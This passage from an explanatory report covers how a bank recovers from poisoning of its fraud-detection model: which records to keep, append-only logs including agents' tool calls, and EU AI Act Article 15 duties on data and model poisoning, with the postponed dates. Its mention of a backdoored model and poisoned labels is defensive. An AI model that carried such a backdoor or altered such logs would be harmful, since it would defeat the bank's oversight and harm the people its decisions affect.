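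| Revoke credentials | What each credential can access, and where copies are stored | The attacker may keep a working key |
| Find affected versions | The data, code and parent checkpoint behind each model | The bank must suspect every model |
| Restore model and data | Clean copies with hashes, and the versions that ran together | The bank cannot tell a clean copy from an altered one |
| Retrain | The source and delivery date of every label | The bank cannot separate false labels from good ones |
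| Review past decisions | Each payment's input, score, threshold, model version, action and approver | The bank cannot find the decisions the bad model made |

An attacker who reaches these records can alter them too, so the bank should store them where the training and screening software can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. *APPA* includes an append-only log of this kind for agents. An agent's log also needs to include the exact tool calls the model made and copies of the documents it read, since a document may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

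### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 makes some of these protections a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by use. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the text with the 2026 amendments marked. The Article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning (attacks on the training data) and model poisoning (attacks on pre-trained components used in training). The Act's definition of model poisoning is narrower than the NIST taxonomy's, which covers any direct change to a model.

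The Article requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks but does not specify which measures are sufficient, so a developer has to justify its choice of, for example, data checks or a certified defence. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. Whether this covers a label supplier might be disputed, because the supplier is authorised to write to the data, but the wording on data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised parties. For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

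Other Articles of the Act support recovery. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months can be too short: if the bank put a backdoored model into use on 1 April and found the backdoor in December, the log would no longer cover April or May. The Act also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override or stop it, and that providers help them stay aware of automation bias. A provider that finds its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

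The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates:

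| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or parts of products, under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems already on sale have more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this grace period depends on whether at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date.

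The bank's fraud model would probably fall outside Article 15, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. If the same bank used a model to decide who gets a loan, and bought its training labels from the same supplier, the duties on data poisoning would apply to that model from December 2027.
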